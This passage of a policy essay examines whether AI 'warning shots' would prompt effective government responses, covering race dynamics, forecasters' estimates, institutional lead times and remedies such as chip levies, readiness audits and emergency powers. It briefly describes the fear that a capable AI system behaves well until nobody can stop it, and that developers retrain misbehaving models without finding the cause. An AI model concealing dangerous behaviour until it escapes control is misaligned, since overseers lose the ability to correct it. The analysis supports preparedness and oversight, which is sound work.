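Tracing a disaster to AI may be hard, however. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) lists conditions for an effective warning shot. Among other things, it must come early enough, people must blame AI for it and want limits on AI as a result, and someone must have a policy ready. People might not blame AI for an engineered pandemic, because the virus might carry no sign that AI helped design it. The pandemic could also increase demand for AI to find a vaccine. A cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, but it is still unconfirmed whether AI played a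 part.

Companies might even speed up after a warning shot. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster hurts every competitor equally. News that the disaster would be worse than expected gives no competitor a particular reason to stop, and a company that trusts its own system more than its rivals' has a stronger reason to finish first. A warning shot slows the race only if it leads to rules that change the payoffs, for example by making the responsible company pay for the harm. This result assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, which is far from certain in a market with several strong companies.

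In the replies to Soares, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected warning shots to affect AI companies more than governments. OpenAI's decision to pause its own training in September 2026 fits that prediction. In the same discussion, the forecaster Eli Lifland estimated three probabilities: a 75% chance of at least one warning shot, a 50% chance that people working on AI safety would have a good plan for it, and a 35% chance that they could get the plan adopted. Together, these give about a 13% chance of a warning shot leading to the planned response. Lifland thought such a response had only a 5% chance of turning a coming disaster into a good outcome, which brings the overall chance of success below 1%. These are quick guesses, but they suggest that a warning shot may be more likely than any of the later steps needed to benefit from it.

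### Whether the response would come too late

Money can arrive within weeks of a crisis, but much of what it has to pay for takes years.

| What a government needs | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| A new agency | US airport screening after the 2001 attacks | About ten weeks to create in law |
| Expert staff | UK AI Security Institute, from about 30 technical staff to more than 100 | About two years |
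| Binding rules | EU AI Act, from proposal to fines for developers of general-purpose models | About five years |

Test methods are harder to schedule, because researchers have to invent them and a new generation of models can make them obsolete. Mengesha argues that the international systems for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks grew over decades of practice, and that governments may not have that long to learn with AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, judged in 2025 that governments were underprepared for a major AI incident in the next one to three years.

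The delay matters more if the gap between the first recoverable crisis and an unrecoverable one is short. Suppose building useful capacity takes two years, and an unrecoverable crisis is equally likely at any moment after the first recoverable one. The chance that the capacity comes too late is 18% if the average gap is ten years and 49% if it is three. There may also never be an unrecoverable crisis, in which case capacity built after the first crisis would still help with later ones, as a levee built after a flood protects against the next flood.

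People who expect AI developers to learn gradually from accidents can cite aviation, where investigators study every crash and flying has become very safe. Yudkowsky and Soares address this comparison in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers could identify the probable cause and fix it because they understood the spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers usually retrain a misbehaving model until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out what caused it.

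This may be too pessimistic about what investigators can learn. The British institute examined its July incident and published the results, and a government can improve its security without fully understanding the model that broke through it. The deeper disagreement is about whether small failures resemble the catastrophe. If dangerous systems first fail in clumsy and visible ways, governments and companies should learn a lot from repeated incidents. But if a capable system behaves well until nobody can stop it, as Shulman and Thornley fear, earlier incidents will mostly have involved weaker systems with different faults.

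Governments could also respond to a crisis by spending money on the wrong danger. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon, and AI companies then arguing that they must hurry to build better defenses against pandemics. They compare this to how officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the September 11 attacks to justify doing so. Even ordinary monitoring can favor familiar harms. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests that governments may need only passive scanning for kinds of incidents that have not yet occurred, and should concentrate investigators on those that are spreading. That is sensible for fraud, but it would leave almost no staff to watch for an unprecedented danger.

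### Remedies for each cause

Automatic funding would help if the problem is that officials gain nothing from renewing the budget each year. Jones raises the possibility of taxing GPUs, the chips used to train AI, to fund safety research. A 0.1% levy on $100 billion of chip sales would raise $100 million, ten times what Congress gave the American testing center in fiscal 2026. The law would have to make the transfer mandatory, unlike BRIC's set-aside, and fund the work it requires, unlike the asteroid law of 2005. One drawback is that an agency whose income rises with chip sales has a reason to want the industry to grow.

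If voters and legislators can't see preparedness work, published readiness audits could show it to them. An auditor could stage a mock incident and report how long the agency took to reach the developer, examine the model and warn people at risk. The report could leave out technical details that would help an attacker. Auditors should publish it before the budget vote, as with levee inspections.

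Mengesha proposes a related public registry, in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for a given scenario. The plan would state what they would do, what would trigger that response and what resources they had committed. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios, which might reduce distrust and the risk of capture. Companies could also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when a trigger was met. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cautions that it is hard to prepare for unknown incidents, so the exercises should include some scenarios that nobody has planned for.

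Where passing legislation would delay a response, governments can enact powers in advance that take effect only in an emergency. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers agree beforehand on what counts as an incident and report incidents promptly. A government agency would then have the authority to examine the system and contain the harm. China already has something similar on paper. It classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and a national standards committee has adapted the four phases of the country's Emergency Response Law to AI, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Emergency powers are easy to abuse, so a democracy would want a narrow trigger, quick court review, and an expiry date.

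Governments unsure about the size of the risk from AI can start with measures whose benefits would exceed their costs even if that risk proved small. In *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety*, the economist Tabarrok (2026) argues that AI makes pandemics more likely because it can guide would-be weapon makers through laboratory work. Better detection of new diseases would help against both such an attack and a natural outbreak. Shulman and Thornley's calculation from Covid-19 supports paying for it even if AI adds no risk.
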